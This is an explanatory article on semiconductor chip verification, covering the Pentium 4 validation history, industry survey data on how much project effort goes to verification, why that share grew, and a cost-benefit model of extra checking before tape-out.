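# How the chip industry came to spend most of its effort on verification, and what that suggests for AI developers

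## What is chip verification, and why is it done before manufacture?

Chip verification means checking that a computer chip's design behaves as its makers intend. Engineers do most of it before the chip is manufactured, while the design still exists only as code. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of electronic switches called transistors, and nobody can rearrange them once a factory has printed them. By 2001 verification had become the dominant cost of designing a chip, according to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Design* (2001), an industry planning document. Chipmakers have been deciding for decades how much to spend on finding out how a product behaves before they release it, and companies that train the most capable AI models face a similar decision.

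### From specification to volume production

A chip project begins with a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do. For a processor, the kind of chip that runs programs, the specification lists the instructions the chip must accept, the result each must give, and targets for speed and power use. Designers then write the logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which defines, for each tick of the chip's clock, which values move between its small storage cells and what happens to them on the way. RTL code looks much like a computer program, but it describes circuits that all operate at the same time.

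Verification starts as soon as pieces of this code exist. Engineers run the code on chosen inputs, compare the results with the specification and report any flaws to the designers. Meanwhile, software turns the RTL description into a network of simple logic gates, and engineers decide where each gate and wire will sit on the silicon. When the company is satisfied, it releases the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, which SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* likens to a group of stencils, and uses them to print the circuit layer by layer.

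The first chips to come back from the factory are called first silicon. Engineers mount them on special boards and run real software on them at full speed, a process called post-silicon validation. *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, 2017) explains that just getting a new chip to switch on reliably can take from a few days to a week. The company then decides whether to begin volume production based on the number and type of flaws still turning up, the chip's measured speed and power use, and how well it tolerates electrical noise.

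Intel's Pentium 4, a desktop processor with 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL code, shows how long this can take. *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, Bentley's 2001 account from inside the company, gives the dates. Designers began the RTL code in late 1996 and had largely finished it, corrections aside, by the middle of 1998. Tape-out came in December 1999, and the first packaged chips arrived a month later. Intel approved volume production in October 2000. The design therefore spent about three years as code and ten months being made and tested as silicon, an Intel record for a processor of that family with a new internal design.

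### Verification, manufacturing test and post-silicon validation

Engineers use these words loosely (Intel calls verification "pre-silicon validation"), but the three activities catch different things.

A flaw in the Pentium 4's multiplier shows what verification is for. When a processor multiplies two numbers, the exact product often has more digits than the result can hold, so the circuit drops the extra digits and rounds. A "sticky bit" records whether any of the dropped digits were nonzero. Bentley's colleagues found that in the "round up" mode the multiplier set this bit wrongly for certain pairs of inputs, which can make the last digit of the answer wrong. The mistake was in the logic, so every chip made from that design would have had it.

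Manufacturing test looks for chips that come out broken even though the design is correct, for example because a speck of dust landed on the silicon. *Manufacturing Test* (Abraham, 2020) explains that test engineers commonly assume a defect makes some wire behave as if it were stuck at 0 or at 1. They choose inputs for which a stuck wire would change the output, and a testing machine applies those inputs to every chip before it ships. This would catch a wire stuck at 0 inside the multiplier, which verification could not have found because the design was correct.

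Post-silicon validation catches slow paths, among other flaws. A signal has to get through a chain of transistors within one clock cycle. If a chain is slower than the design tools predicted, the chip calculates correctly at a low clock speed but makes errors at full speed, perhaps only when it is hot or when the supply voltage dips. Engineers often learn of such a flaw only when they run the silicon, because a simulation of RTL code represents signals as zeros and ones and doesn't model temperature. Transistors also vary a little from chip to chip, so a slow path may cause errors in some copies and not others.

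Running real software at full speed also exposes logic flaws that got past verification. Abraham reproduces a breakdown from N. Hakim of Intel in which engineers found 98% of logic flaws before tape-out and 2% after. For circuit flaws, such as slow paths, the split was 90% and 10%. These figures come from one company and exclude flaws that nobody found.

### Why nobody can test a design exhaustively

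Engineers can't check a multiplier for 64-bit numbers by trying every multiplication, because it would take too long. Each of the two numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so there are 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need roughly 10²² years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. A million such machines working in parallel would still need about 10¹⁶ years.

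Random sampling does not help much when a flaw is rare. Bentley put the chance of hitting the sticky-bit flaw with purely random numbers at about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰. At a billion random multiplications a second, hitting it once would take about 16,000 years on average.

A multiplier is an easy case, because its answer depends only on the two numbers it is given. A processor also has internal state, meaning that what it does next depends on what its storage cells hold from earlier. A design with *n* one-bit cells has up to 2ⁿ states, so doubling the number of cells squares the number of possible states. A hundred cells allow about 10³⁰ states and two hundred about 10⁶⁰, and a processor has vastly more cells than that. The chip will never reach many of these states in use, but the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors says that doubling the transistors probably doubles the storage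 cells and roughly squares the number of states the chip can reach.

Timing also makes flaws harder to find. Mishra and colleagues describe a chip on which two blocks each send a message to a third within one clock tick of each other, when the third block's queue has only one free slot. The queue overflows and the system may eventually crash. If the third block had cleared one item slightly sooner, the queue would not have overflowed. A test reveals the flaw only if it produces all these conditions together. Many of the flaws that reach customers also depend on some kind of coincidence. The database *RemembERR* covers 1,128 distinct errata, which are known flaws that makers publish for products on sale, in Intel and AMD processors between 2008 and 2022. About 49% of them appear only when two or more different types of trigger occur together.

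### Simulation, emulation and formal verification

Since they cannot try everything, verification engineers have to choose what to try and how.

In simulation, ordinary computers calculate what the RTL code would do, tick by tick, for inputs that the engineers supply. The engineers can inspect any signal inside the design, but Mishra and colleagues estimate that simulation runs about a billion times slower than the finished chip, so starting an operating system would take years.

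Engineers emulate a design by loading it into special hardware, such as reprogrammable chips, that reproduces its logic. Emulation runs a hundred to a thousand times faster than simulation, which is fast enough to start an operating system in hours. On reprogrammable chips, however, engineers can watch only a few thousand internal signals and must pick them in advance.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property for every allowed input. Intel found the sticky-bit flaw this way, but the tools of the time could not handle a whole processor, so Intel concentrated its proofs on areas such as the arithmetic units and the instruction-decoding logic.

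Simulation can cover very little of a chip's life. Intel's model of the full Pentium 4 ran at 3 to 5 clock ticks a second on the Pentium III computers that did much of the work, though models of single sections ran faster. With several thousand computers running day and night, the team had simulated 238 billion ticks by tape-out. A customer's chip running at a billion ticks a second would get through that many in about four minutes (Bentley's own estimate is two).

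Companies usually give this work to a verification team that is separate from the design team. Intel's Pentium 4 verification team grew from 10 people to about 70 in 1997 and 1998, mostly by hiring new graduates, and it found almost 5,000 of the 7,855 logic flaws on file at tape-out. One reason for the split is that designers who misread the specification will carry the same misreading into their own tests. Intel's study of the flaws' causes gives this some support. It traced 11.4% of the flaws it analysed to miscommunication, for instance between designers of neighbouring units who made wrong assumptions about each other's work. A drawback of the split is that designers can come to rely on the verification team to catch their mistakes. The study classed a further 12.7% of the flaws as "goof", which covered typing errors and haste but also cases where the designer was counting on testing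 to find the mistakes.

### Why a late flaw is expensive

Engineers can correct a logic flaw before tape-out by editing code and rerunning the checks, but correcting it afterward requires a respin, another round of manufacturing with at least some new masks. The most advanced chips need more than 60 printed layers, each with its own mask. In Semiconductor Engineering's panel discussion *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, lithographer Harry Levinson put the cost of a full mask set for a complex design at $10 million to $20 million.

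The delay can do more harm than the expense. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that factories typically need 120 days to turn a design into finished silicon for chips of the 2-nanometre generation, which is among the most advanced. The Japanese manufacturer Rapidus promises to do it in 50. In either case, the company also needs time to find the cause of the fault, change the design and verify it again. Companies often set launch dates years in advance, around holiday or back-to-school sales, and a product that misses its season can lose its market. Intel's Ice Lake server chip first powered on in December 2018 and went on sale in April 2021, after what SemiAnalysis describes as many new spins.

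Finding the cause of a flaw is also harder on silicon. Engineers can follow only about a hundred internal signals in any one run of a physical chip, and they have to build in the circuitry for this before they know which flaws they will be looking for. Mishra and colleagues estimate that circuitry for purposes like this takes up more than 20% of the design. A team also cannot fix flaws one at a time, as programmers do, because no company can pay for a respin for every flaw. The team has to work around each flaw and keep testing the same silicon, while making sure the workaround does not hide the next flaw.

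### What can still change after manufacture

A design flaw is in every chip made from that design, unlike a dust defect, which spoils only one. *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing* (Yan, 2025) quotes a notice in which Intel tells hardware and software makers to assume that every erratum listed for a version of a chip is present in every chip of that version. Nobody can rewire those chips, so the only way to fix them is to change the code that runs in or on them, and this works only where the designers left something adjustable.

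Many processors carry out their more complex instructions by running short internal programs, called microcode, and the maker can issue replacements that load when the computer starts. Updates to firmware, the software that sets up the hardware at start-up, can change other settings. AMD used both kinds of update to address a flaw in its Zen 5 processors. Two of the three forms of RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers to programs, returned zero too often while signalling success. AMD published a bulletin in October 2025 and released the updates over the following months. In the meantime, it advised programmers to use the unaffected form, to treat a zero as a failure and try again, or to hide the instruction from software. Linux developers had already decided to disable the instruction on these chips temporarily, according to Linux Journal's *AMD Confirms Zen 5 RNG Flaw*.

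Switching a feature off is often the simplest remedy, but the customer loses function or speed. The Pentium 4 needed this remedy despite all the flaws Intel had removed before tape-out. Sarangi and co-authors reported in 2007 that prefetching was temporarily disabled in machines with several processors because of problems in the chip's cache and in its prefetch engine, which fetches data from memory before a program needs it.

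Chip makers suggest no workaround for many flaws, including 35.9% of Intel's errata and 28.1% of AMD's in the *RemembERR* database, though these shares count trivial and serious errata equally. Some serious flaws also lack a good workaround. In 2024, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed GhostWrite, a flaw in the C910 processor from the Chinese company T-Head that lets any program read and overwrite the computer's physical memory. *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024) reports that the only protection was to disable the chip's vector extension, which also disabled core functions of the processor. The researchers knew of no workable remedy for another flaw, which lets an ordinary program halt T-Head's C906 processor.

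## How much of a chip project's effort goes into verification?

Chip engineers usually say that verification takes 70 percent of a project's effort, but nobody seems to know where that number came from. Harry Foster runs the industry's main survey on the subject and is chief verification scientist at Siemens, which sells verification tools. In Siemens' *Part 4*, a blog post about the 2010 survey, he wrote that every verification paper he had recently reviewed for conferences seemed to open with the 70 percent claim, and that he knew of no reliable source for it.

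Other estimates differ, and they don't all measure the same thing. Around 2001 Andreas Bechtolsheim, a vice president at Cisco, told a seminar that verification took 80% of chip development time. The trade site Design & Reuse noted that he had invested in design-software companies sponsoring the event. The analyst Gary Smith, cited in *Is methodology the highway out of verification hell?* (Bacchini, Moretti and colleagues, 2005), put verification at 30% to 70% of the schedule, depending on the size of the design. Bergeron's textbook *Writing Testbenches using SystemVerilog* (2006) gives 60% to 80% of a design group's effort, but it counts all debugging and every check for correctness. By that definition, a designer who uses a waveform viewer to plot a design's signals over time is doing verification.

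People kept citing the 70 percent figure after survey data became available. In *Verification claims 70% of the chip design schedule!* (2012), a blog post, the practitioner Jalan concedes that people had repeated the figure for almost two decades without evidence, but argues that it had probably since come true. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, an article on the 2022 survey, puts verification at about 70% of project time since 2008. But none of the averages that Foster published for the surveys from 2007 to 2020 exceeded 57%.

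Foster explained in Siemens' *Part 5*, on the 2012 survey, that engineers had heard the number so often that they would be inclined to repeat it if asked directly. He asked narrower questions instead, about what share of project time went into verification, how many engineers of each kind were on the project at its peak, and how those engineers divided their time.

### The surveys behind the numbers

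Collett International Research ran the first two surveys of this kind, in 2002 and 2004. The next was in 2007, when Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip-design software that now belongs to Siemens, paid Far West Research to run one, according to Siemens' *Prologue*. All three covered only North America. Mentor hired Wilson Research Group to run a worldwide survey in 2010, and Wilson has run one every two years since.

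The survey samples vary a lot in size. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) lists 201 participants for 2004, 401 for 2007, 314 for 2010, 1,886 for 2014 and 1,492 for 2020. The 2010 figure is odd because Siemens had earlier described that survey as twice the size of the 2007 one. The most recent survey had 604 participants.

Wilson collects the answers, but the sponsor writes the questions and analyzes the results, as Foster's written report of the same title shows. A company that sells verification tools has an interest in showing that verification is a heavy and growing burden. Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*, on the 2016 survey, describes several precautions against bias. He kept Collett's wording wherever he could so that the answers would be comparable over time, and he left Mentor's customer list out of the mailing. Participants did not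 know who was paying for the survey, and each invitation carried a single-use code so that nobody could respond more than once.

These steps don't determine who answers. Until 2022 the mailing lists included members of the Verification Academy, a Siemens website for verification engineers, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. People who join such a site may well work on projects that take verification more seriously than most. The 2010 survey shows how much the lists can matter. Most of its answers came from a single list of engineers on advanced projects. Foster later dropped the 2010 results from his analysis of which techniques the industry uses, though he kept them for headcount.

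Foster gives a margin of error of ±2.36% for 2016. This covers only random sampling error, not any tendency for participants to misremember their projects in the same direction. It also applies to the whole sample of 1,738, which mixes two kinds of project. Some participants work on IC/ASIC designs, the surveys' term for chips whose circuits are permanently fixed at the factory. Others work on FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that engineers also use for emulation. Only 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 worked on IC/ASIC designs, and the same formula gives a margin of about ±5.5 points for that group. The figures below are for IC/ASIC projects unless the text mentions FPGAs.

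Each survey participant describes one project, and every average in the surveys gives each project equal weight. A small sensor chip therefore affects the average share of project time spent on verification as much as a processor that hundreds of people work on. About a third of the IC/ASIC participants in 2020 were working on designs with fewer than a million logic gates, which is tiny by current standards.

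### Project time

According to Foster, the average project spent 46% of its time on verification in 2007, 56% in 2012 and 2014, and 55% in 2016. Siemens' *Part 8* reports an average of 53% for 2018 and calls it remarkable that the share had held steady since 2012 while designs kept growing. The average was 56% in 2020. For the latest survey, Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives only "roughly half of project time". That figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because in 2024 Siemens changed how it recruits participants.

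The 2007 figure in this series is uncertain. Siemens had earlier reported an average of 49% from the same Far West survey, so verification's share rose by either seven or ten points between 2007 and 2012. Some of that rise may come from comparing North American projects with projects worldwide. The later figures are also inconsistent, though less so. Foster's 2020 slides give 57% for 2014 and 54% for 2016, each one point away from what he had published before. The surveys support only the broad conclusion that the share was a little under half in 2007 and a little over half for most of the next decade.

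Individual projects differ far more than the yearly averages do. Some spend less than 20% of their time in verification and others more than 80%. Siemens' *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, explains that projects at the low end mostly assemble already verified blocks, while those at the high end have a lot of newly written logic.

FPGA projects have traditionally put less of their effort into verification, averaging 46% in 2014, about ten points below other chips. Siemens attributes this to an old habit of loading the design onto a real chip as soon as possible and finding the flaws in the lab. FPGA teams can work this way because they can reprogram the chip, whereas other teams would need a respin. But the gap has been closing, and by 2020 the FPGA average was 51%.

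### Who does the work

Headcounts show a much larger change than project time does. In 2007 the average project had 7.8 design engineers and 4.8 verification engineers at its peak. By 2012 the two groups were almost equal, and in 2016 there were 10.48 design engineers and 11.6 verification engineers.

Most of this growth happened early. According to Siemens, the number of verification engineers per project grew by 12.6% a year between 2007 and 2014, and the number of designers by 3.8%. Both then stopped growing for several years, and the 2020 survey found 11.4 verification engineers and 10.3 designers per project. For 2007 to 2022, Siemens gives annual growth rates of 6.2% for verification engineers and 2.7% for designers, which compound to about two and a half times as many verification engineers and one and a half times as many designers.

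Bigger designs need bigger teams, but the ratio of designers to verification engineers hardly changes with size. In 2020, projects of under a million gates averaged 5.1 designers and 4.7 verification engineers, and projects of over 80 million gates averaged 16.3 and 17.6. This seems at odds with Smith's 2005 estimate, in which size could more than double verification's share of the schedule.

The type of chip seems to matter more. Foster writes that five verification engineers per designer is not unusual in some market segments, such as processors. SemiWiki reports that in a later conference talk he said he was starting to see similar ratios in chips for cars, which surprised him.

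Designers themselves spend about half their time on verification. The share was 46% in 2007, peaked at 53% in 2012, fell to 47% in 2016 and was 49% in 2022. According to Siemens' *Part 5*, on the 2010 survey, designers run small experiments on code they have just written, and some test whole blocks. They also track down problems reported by a separate verification team.

Verification engineers spend more time on debugging than on anything else. Debugging means working out why a test has failed, and the fault may lie in the design, in an ambiguous specification or in the testbench, the code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks its outputs. Debugging took 39% of their time in 2016, 44% in 2018, 41% in 2020 and 47% in 2022. In 2016, building testbenches took 22%, writing tests and running simulations together took another 22%, and planning the tests took 14%.

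Foster says managers find debugging hard to schedule because the time it takes varies so much between projects. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Debug*, Anupam Bakshi, who heads the design-tool company Agnisys, blames unclear specifications, mostly at the points where one part of a chip meets another. That fits Intel's finding that miscommunication caused some of the Pentium 4's flaws.

### Turning headcounts into a share of effort

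These answers allow a rough estimate of the quantity that the 70 percent figure is supposed to describe. Assume that verification engineers spend all their time on verification, and add the part of the designers' time that goes into it:

share of effort = (verification engineers + design engineers × their share of time on verification) ÷ (verification engineers + design engineers)

For 2007, this gives (4.8 + 7.8 × 0.46) ÷ (4.8 + 7.8) ≈ 8.4 ÷ 12.6 ≈ 67%. For 2016, it gives (11.6 + 10.48 × 0.47) ÷ (11.6 + 10.48) ≈ 16.5 ÷ 22.1 ≈ 75%.

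The table repeats the calculation for the surveys up to 2020. The data up to 2016 come from Foster's paper on the 2016 survey, except for the 2010 project time, which comes from Siemens. The data for 2018 and 2020 come from Foster's slides.

| Survey | Project time in verification | Peak design engineers | Peak verification engineers | Designers' time on verification | Estimated share of effort |
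|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46% | 7.8 | 4.8 | 46% | 67% |
| 2010 | 56% | 8.1 | 7.6 | 51% | 75% |
| 2012 | 56% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 53% | 76% |
| 2014 | 56% | 10.1 | 11.0 | 47% | 75% |
| 2016 | 55% | 10.5 | 11.6 | 47% | 75% |
| 2018 | 53% | 10.5 | 11.0 | 46% | 74% |
| 2020 | 56% | 10.3 | 11.4 | 47% | 75% |

(For 2014, Foster's later publications have designers spending 53% of their time on verification instead of 47%. That would raise the estimate for that year to 78%.)

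So the folklore was not far off, if "effort" means the working time of design and verification engineers. The estimate was a little below 70% in 2007 and has been a little above it since. It has stayed flat since 2010, even though teams kept growing until the mid-2010s. For a processor project with five verification engineers per designer, the same calculation gives about 91%.

The result depends heavily on counting the designers' own checking as verification, as Bergeron did. Verification engineers alone made up 38% of the two groups in 2007 and 53% in 2016. Someone who counts designers' debugging as design work could therefore conclude from the same survey that verification takes about half the effort.

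Foster himself has been more cautious. In Siemens' post on the 2010 survey, he went through the headcounts and how designers spend their time, then asked whether he could state conclusively that 70 percent of a project's effort goes into verification. He answered "No", and would say only that the effort, whatever it was, seemed to be increasing.

### Why the estimate is higher than project time

Engineers who answer a question about project time are probably thinking mostly of calendar time, which doesn't reflect how many people are working. Suppose ten engineers spend nine months mainly on design, and then twenty engineers spend eleven months mainly on verification. Verification takes up 55% of the calendar time but 71% of the effort (220 of 310 person-months). In real projects, design and verification overlap for most of their length, so respondents must decide for themselves how to divide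 the months when both are going on.

The two measures also cover different people. The effort estimate includes only design engineers and verification engineers. The 2020 survey's list of job titles also includes system architects, software engineers, test engineers, product engineers and managers. A project also needs people to place the gates and wires on the silicon. Only some of these people do verification work. If the average project in 2016 had employed eleven more people who did no verification, the estimate would have fallen from 75% to 50%.

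Peak headcount is a poor measure of person-months because it leaves out how long each group stayed at its peak size. Intel's Pentium 4 verification team, for example, was far smaller at the start than at its peak. On the average 2016 project, verification's share of the two groups' time would have been 66% if verification engineers had averaged half their peak number over the whole project while designers stayed at full strength, and 84% if the reverse were true. The surveys don't show which is closer to the truth, but verification takes well over half the time on either assumption.

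### A project's share is not a company's share

A survey of design and verification teams leaves out much of a chip company's work. If the company owns factories, it also pays for research into manufacturing processes, which can take years and serves many products at once. It also writes software for its chips, such as the drivers that let an operating system use them.

Counting software developers could greatly lower verification's share of a chip project's effort. Foster, in *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, shows an estimate by the market research firm VDC that about 326,000 software developers and 159,000 hardware developers were working on embedded systems worldwide in 2007. (Embedded systems are the computers inside other products, such as phones and cars.) Those figures cover a broader industry than chipmaking. But if a chip company had the same two-to-one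 ratio, and verification took 75% of its hardware engineers' time and none of its software developers' time, verification would account for only 25% of its engineering effort. Software developers also test their own work, so the share would be higher if that testing were included.

The answer is different again if effort is measured in money. The slides also show that the chip industry's spending on design software of every kind, including verification tools, stayed at about 2% of its revenue from 1996 to 2008. That figure excludes salaries and the computers that run the simulations. Headcounts also leave out the computers.

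It is therefore fair to say that the people who design and verify a chip spend most of their effort on verification, if that includes the checking that designers do themselves. Verification takes about half of a typical project's calendar time, and somewhat more than half in the surveys from 2012 to 2020. These surveys do not support the claim that chip companies spend most of their research budgets, or most of their engineers' time across the whole company, on verification.

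## Why did verification grow faster than design?

Verification grew faster than design mainly because software tools and reused circuits let each designer produce much more, while verification engineers had more behaviour to check in each new chip. Companies paid for the extra checking because flaws found after tape-out are so expensive.

### From the IBM 3081 to the 2001 roadmap

IBM ran into the problem early, in its mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments used. *Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues, 1981), a history of the company's design software, reports 9,000 logic circuits in the 7094 II, 90,000 in the 3033 and 460,000 in the 3081. Without software to check a design, engineers had to build a prototype and run it. When IBM began to put hundreds of circuits on each chip, engineers often built the prototype from older, less dense parts. That became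 harder as chips grew denser, and software models gradually replaced the prototypes.

*EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that the 3081 was the first product for which IBM relied on simulation to check the logic. Engineers found 84% of its logic problems before they had any hardware, and by 2000 IBM's standard was above 96%. Some of verification's growth therefore comes from engineers looking for flaws before any hardware exists that they would once have found on a prototype in the lab.

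In the 1990s the hardest designs to check were microprocessors. To run programs faster, the new processors carried out several instructions at once, took them out of order, and started some before it was certain that the program needed them. IBM also linked many processors into one machine. Its simulator could run a model of the PowerPC 601, a chip with a million transistors, at 350 clock ticks a second, but a model of eight Power3 processors, with 128 million transistors in all, ran at only 10 ticks a second. IBM made up for the slow speed by spreading simulations over hundreds or thousands of workstations, which together could simulate a billion ticks in a weekend.

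According to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers by 2001, and two or three times as many on the most complex designs. Design work was turning into "mere preludes to the main activity of verification". The 2003 edition says only that verification engineers outnumbered designers on these teams. These ratios don't describe the whole industry, since the average project in the 2007 survey still had more designers than verification engineers.

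According to the 2001 roadmap, verification became the bottleneck because chips were becoming more complex very quickly and toolmakers had put more effort into automating other parts of the work.

### How automation raised designers' output

Until the late 1980s, many designers drew circuits gate by gate. Synthesis software automated this by turning RTL code into gates. For the roadmap, the research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated that a designer produced 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001. The largest increase in its estimates, from about 9,000 gates to 40,000, came from reusing small blocks, which are circuits that a team has already designed and can drop into a new chip. The absolute numbers are uncertain, because a Japanese working group's estimate for 1999 was six times as high as Dataquest's.

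Gains in design productivity alone could have raised verification's share of the effort, even if verification had not become any harder. At Dataquest's rates, designing a million gates took 250 designer-years in 1990 and 11 in 2001. If verifying them had taken 50 engineer-years in both cases, verification's share would have risen from 17% to 82%.

Synthesis helps much less with verification because it reproduces the designer's mistakes. If the RTL code handles a full queue wrongly, the gates will too. Equivalence checking can prove that the gates match the code, but engineers seldom have a second complete description to check the code against.

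Reused blocks help designers more than verification engineers for a similar reason. In *Design Reuse without Verification Reuse Is Useless*, Hamid (2012) wrote that reused blocks could make up over 90% of a chip's gates, but that the tools for reusing verification work had not kept up. (Hamid's company, Breker, sells such tools.) A designer can connect a purchased block through a standard interface without knowing much about its insides, but the verification engineer has to find out whether it works with everything around it. In *I created the Verification Gap*, engineers told Narayan and Symons that what one team learned about a block was often lost by the time another team tested the whole chip.

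In 1997 the research consortium SEMATECH warned that design productivity was growing by only 20% a year, while manufacturing productivity was growing by about 40% (Foster, 2013, *Why the design productivity gap never happened*). At those rates, the ratio of manufacturing productivity to design productivity would have risen almost fivefold in ten years. Foster (2021), in *Out of the Verification Crisis*, credits better design automation and a market in reusable blocks with preventing this, but argues that the same remedies won't close the gap in verification.

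Foster had illustrated that gap in a 2009 talk, with growth rates that he introduced as assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors that a factory can put on a chip | 18 months | about 100 times |
| Logic that engineers can design | 2 years | 32 times |
| Logic that engineers can verify | 2.5 years | 16 times |

On these assumptions, a company that wants to verify all the logic its designers can produce will need twice as many verification engineers per designer after ten years. (The slide also gives the last rate as 25% a year, which is slower than doubling every 2.5 years and would yield only about 9 times.)

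Foster's doubling times would multiply the number of verification engineers per designer by 2.8 over 15 years. The number actually grew by a factor of less than 1.7 from 2007 to 2022, according to the growth rates Siemens reports. Companies may have verified less thoroughly than the illustration assumes, or verification tools may have improved faster.

### Why interactions multiply faster than parts

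As a chip gains blocks, the number of connections to check can grow faster than the number of blocks. A chip with 10 blocks has 45 pairs of blocks, and a chip with 100 has 4,950. Most pairs never communicate directly, so the number of connections grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, on the 2018 survey, says it is not uncommon for an advanced chip to have a hundred or more bought-in or reused blocks.

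Timing adds far more cases to check, for example in chips with several processors. Each processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one processor changes a value, the others must discard or update their copies, and the logic that does this must work for any order of events. If two processors each perform five memory operations, there are 252 possible orders. With four processors, there are almost 12 billion. According to the 2001 roadmap, many of the flaws that escaped verification already came from caches and other simultaneous activity. SemiWiki reports that by 2022, 52% of projects had at least two processors on the chip and 15% had eight or more.

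Clocks cause a different difficulty, because many chips have sections that run on unrelated clocks. A signal that crosses between sections may change just as the receiving storage cell reads it. The cell can then hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time, a condition called metastability, and pass on a wrong value. Siemens (2015) notes that simulating RTL code cannot reproduce some such flaws. To find them, engineers need either a gate-level model with timing, which often isn't ready until late in the project, or special tools that look for unprotected crossings in the code.

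Unrelated clocks were already common by the time verification teams stopped growing. The surveys found them on 93% of projects in 2014 and, according to the design-software company Sigasi, on 95% in 2024. They help explain why verification takes so much work, but they can't account for much change over the past decade.

Designers also save power by switching off idle sections. If ten sections can each be on or off, the chip has 1,024 combinations of power states, though designers usually forbid most of them. Verification engineers must check that a section turns back on correctly and that neighbouring sections ignore it while it is off. *Moore's Law v. Verification Complexity*, a talk by an IBM engineer (Baumgartner, 2008), recommends checking first that the power-saving logic doesn't change the chip's normal behaviour. Engineers can then disable that logic for most other tests and verify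 separately that it works.

But a bigger chip is not always much harder to verify. According to Baumgartner, a second copy of a processor core adds no work on the core itself, though it may complicate the system around it, and deeper memories often add little. Handling wider numbers can add much more. IBM could prove a multiply-and-add unit correct for 64-bit numbers by splitting the proof into about 585 cases, each of which its software could handle. For 128-bit numbers, the proof needed about 1,244 cases, and the same method could not practically handle any of them.

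The number of possible states is therefore a poor guide to how much work verification takes. The 2001 roadmap argues that verification might block further progress because each doubling of transistors nearly squares the number of states. But it also acknowledges that no known method could verify some designs with fewer than a hundred storage cells, while others with thousands were easy, and that simulation caught far more errors than the tiny fraction of behaviour it covered would suggest. If effort had grown with the number of states, verification would by now take up nearly all of engineers' time, but its estimated share has been flat since 2010.

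### Firmware, safety and security

Verification engineers also have to check kinds of behaviour that once mattered less or that other people used to check. Firmware can put the hardware into states that no hardware test tried, so engineers need to run the two together before tape-out. A chip that controls a car's brakes must respond safely when part of it fails, so engineers have to simulate failures as well as normal operation. Security is harder to test because the chip must withstand programs written to attack it. Smaller transistors also made stored bits more vulnerable to stray radiation, and Baumgartner describes how designers responded with more and more elaborate error-correcting circuits, which also needed verifying.

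Separate teams may each check their own part and still miss a failure of the whole product. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail because two teams made incompatible assumptions, even when every block is correct, every planned test passes and the software starts in emulation.

Participants in the 2026 survey said that firmware, safety, security, power and clocking problems contributed to respins, as did ordinary logic errors. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Foster argues that verification may have outgrown its traditional definition, but he says that the survey does not show which factors cause respins. The 2026 sample also had especially many participants from processor and AI-chip projects, where these concerns are likely to be common. Most of the growth in verification teams since 2007 came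 before 2014, so concerns that became prominent only recently cannot explain it.

### When another week of checking pays

A company gains from more checking as long as the loss it can expect to avoid is greater than the cost. Suppose that another week of checking would lower the probability of a respin by Δp, that a respin would cost L, and that the week costs c. The company should continue while

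Δp × L > c

Late in a project, when few serious flaws remain, engineers find fewer each week and Δp shrinks. At some point the company should tape out even though it expects some flaws to remain. Companies do take this risk. *Verification = IP = Verification = IP =* (de Geus, 2004) cites a Collett International Research finding that 61% of chip designs needed at least one respin.

As an example, take a chip made with one of the most advanced manufacturing processes. New masks cost about $15 million, the middle of Levinson's range, if the correction affects all of them, and manufacturing takes about 120 days. The other figures here are assumptions:

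- The company needs two more months to find the flaw, correct it and verify the design again, for a total delay of six months.
- Each month of delay costs $10 million in lost profit.
- The project has 50 verification engineers, who cost $250,000 a year each.

A respin then costs $15 million + 6 × $10 million = $75 million. An extra week of checking costs about $0.2 million in pay and, if it delays tape-out, another $2.3 million in lost profit. A week that delays tape-out is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a respin by more than 3.4 percentage points.

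If the company can avoid delaying tape-out by temporarily doubling the team, it pays only the $0.2 million for the same amount of checking, and the threshold falls to about 0.3 points. When delays are expensive, companies have a strong reason to add people instead of time. This may be why verification teams grew so much faster than verification's share of project time.

In 2001 a mask set and a probe card, the fixture that connects a finished chip to the testing machine, together cost about $1 million, according to the roadmap. At that price instead of $15 million, with everything else unchanged, a respin would still cost $61 million, and the threshold would rise from 3.4 points to 4.2. Mask prices make little difference for a product with high sales, because most of the loss comes from the delay.

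They matter more for a product that loses only $1 million for each month of delay. A respin of that chip would cost $7 million at the 2001 price and $21 million at the recent one, and the threshold would drop from 6.7 points to 2.2. (This overstates the change for most chips, since Levinson's estimate is for complex designs and neither price allows for inflation.)

The cost of designing a chip has risen too. The 2001 roadmap put it at about $15 million for a chip in a handheld organiser. Foster reproduces a forecast from the 2007 edition that designing a chip for a portable consumer product, including its software, would cost more than $100 million by about 2012. A company will start a project this expensive only if it expects large sales, and large sales make a delay more costly.

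The same reasoning helps explain why processor teams have so many verification engineers. The loss from a flaw grows with the number of chips sold, but the cost of looking for it does not. The roadmap notes that the high return on a successful microprocessor can pay for labour-intensive methods that would be too slow and expensive for other chips. A flaw that reaches customers can also cost much more than a respin, as Intel found when it had to replace Pentium processors.

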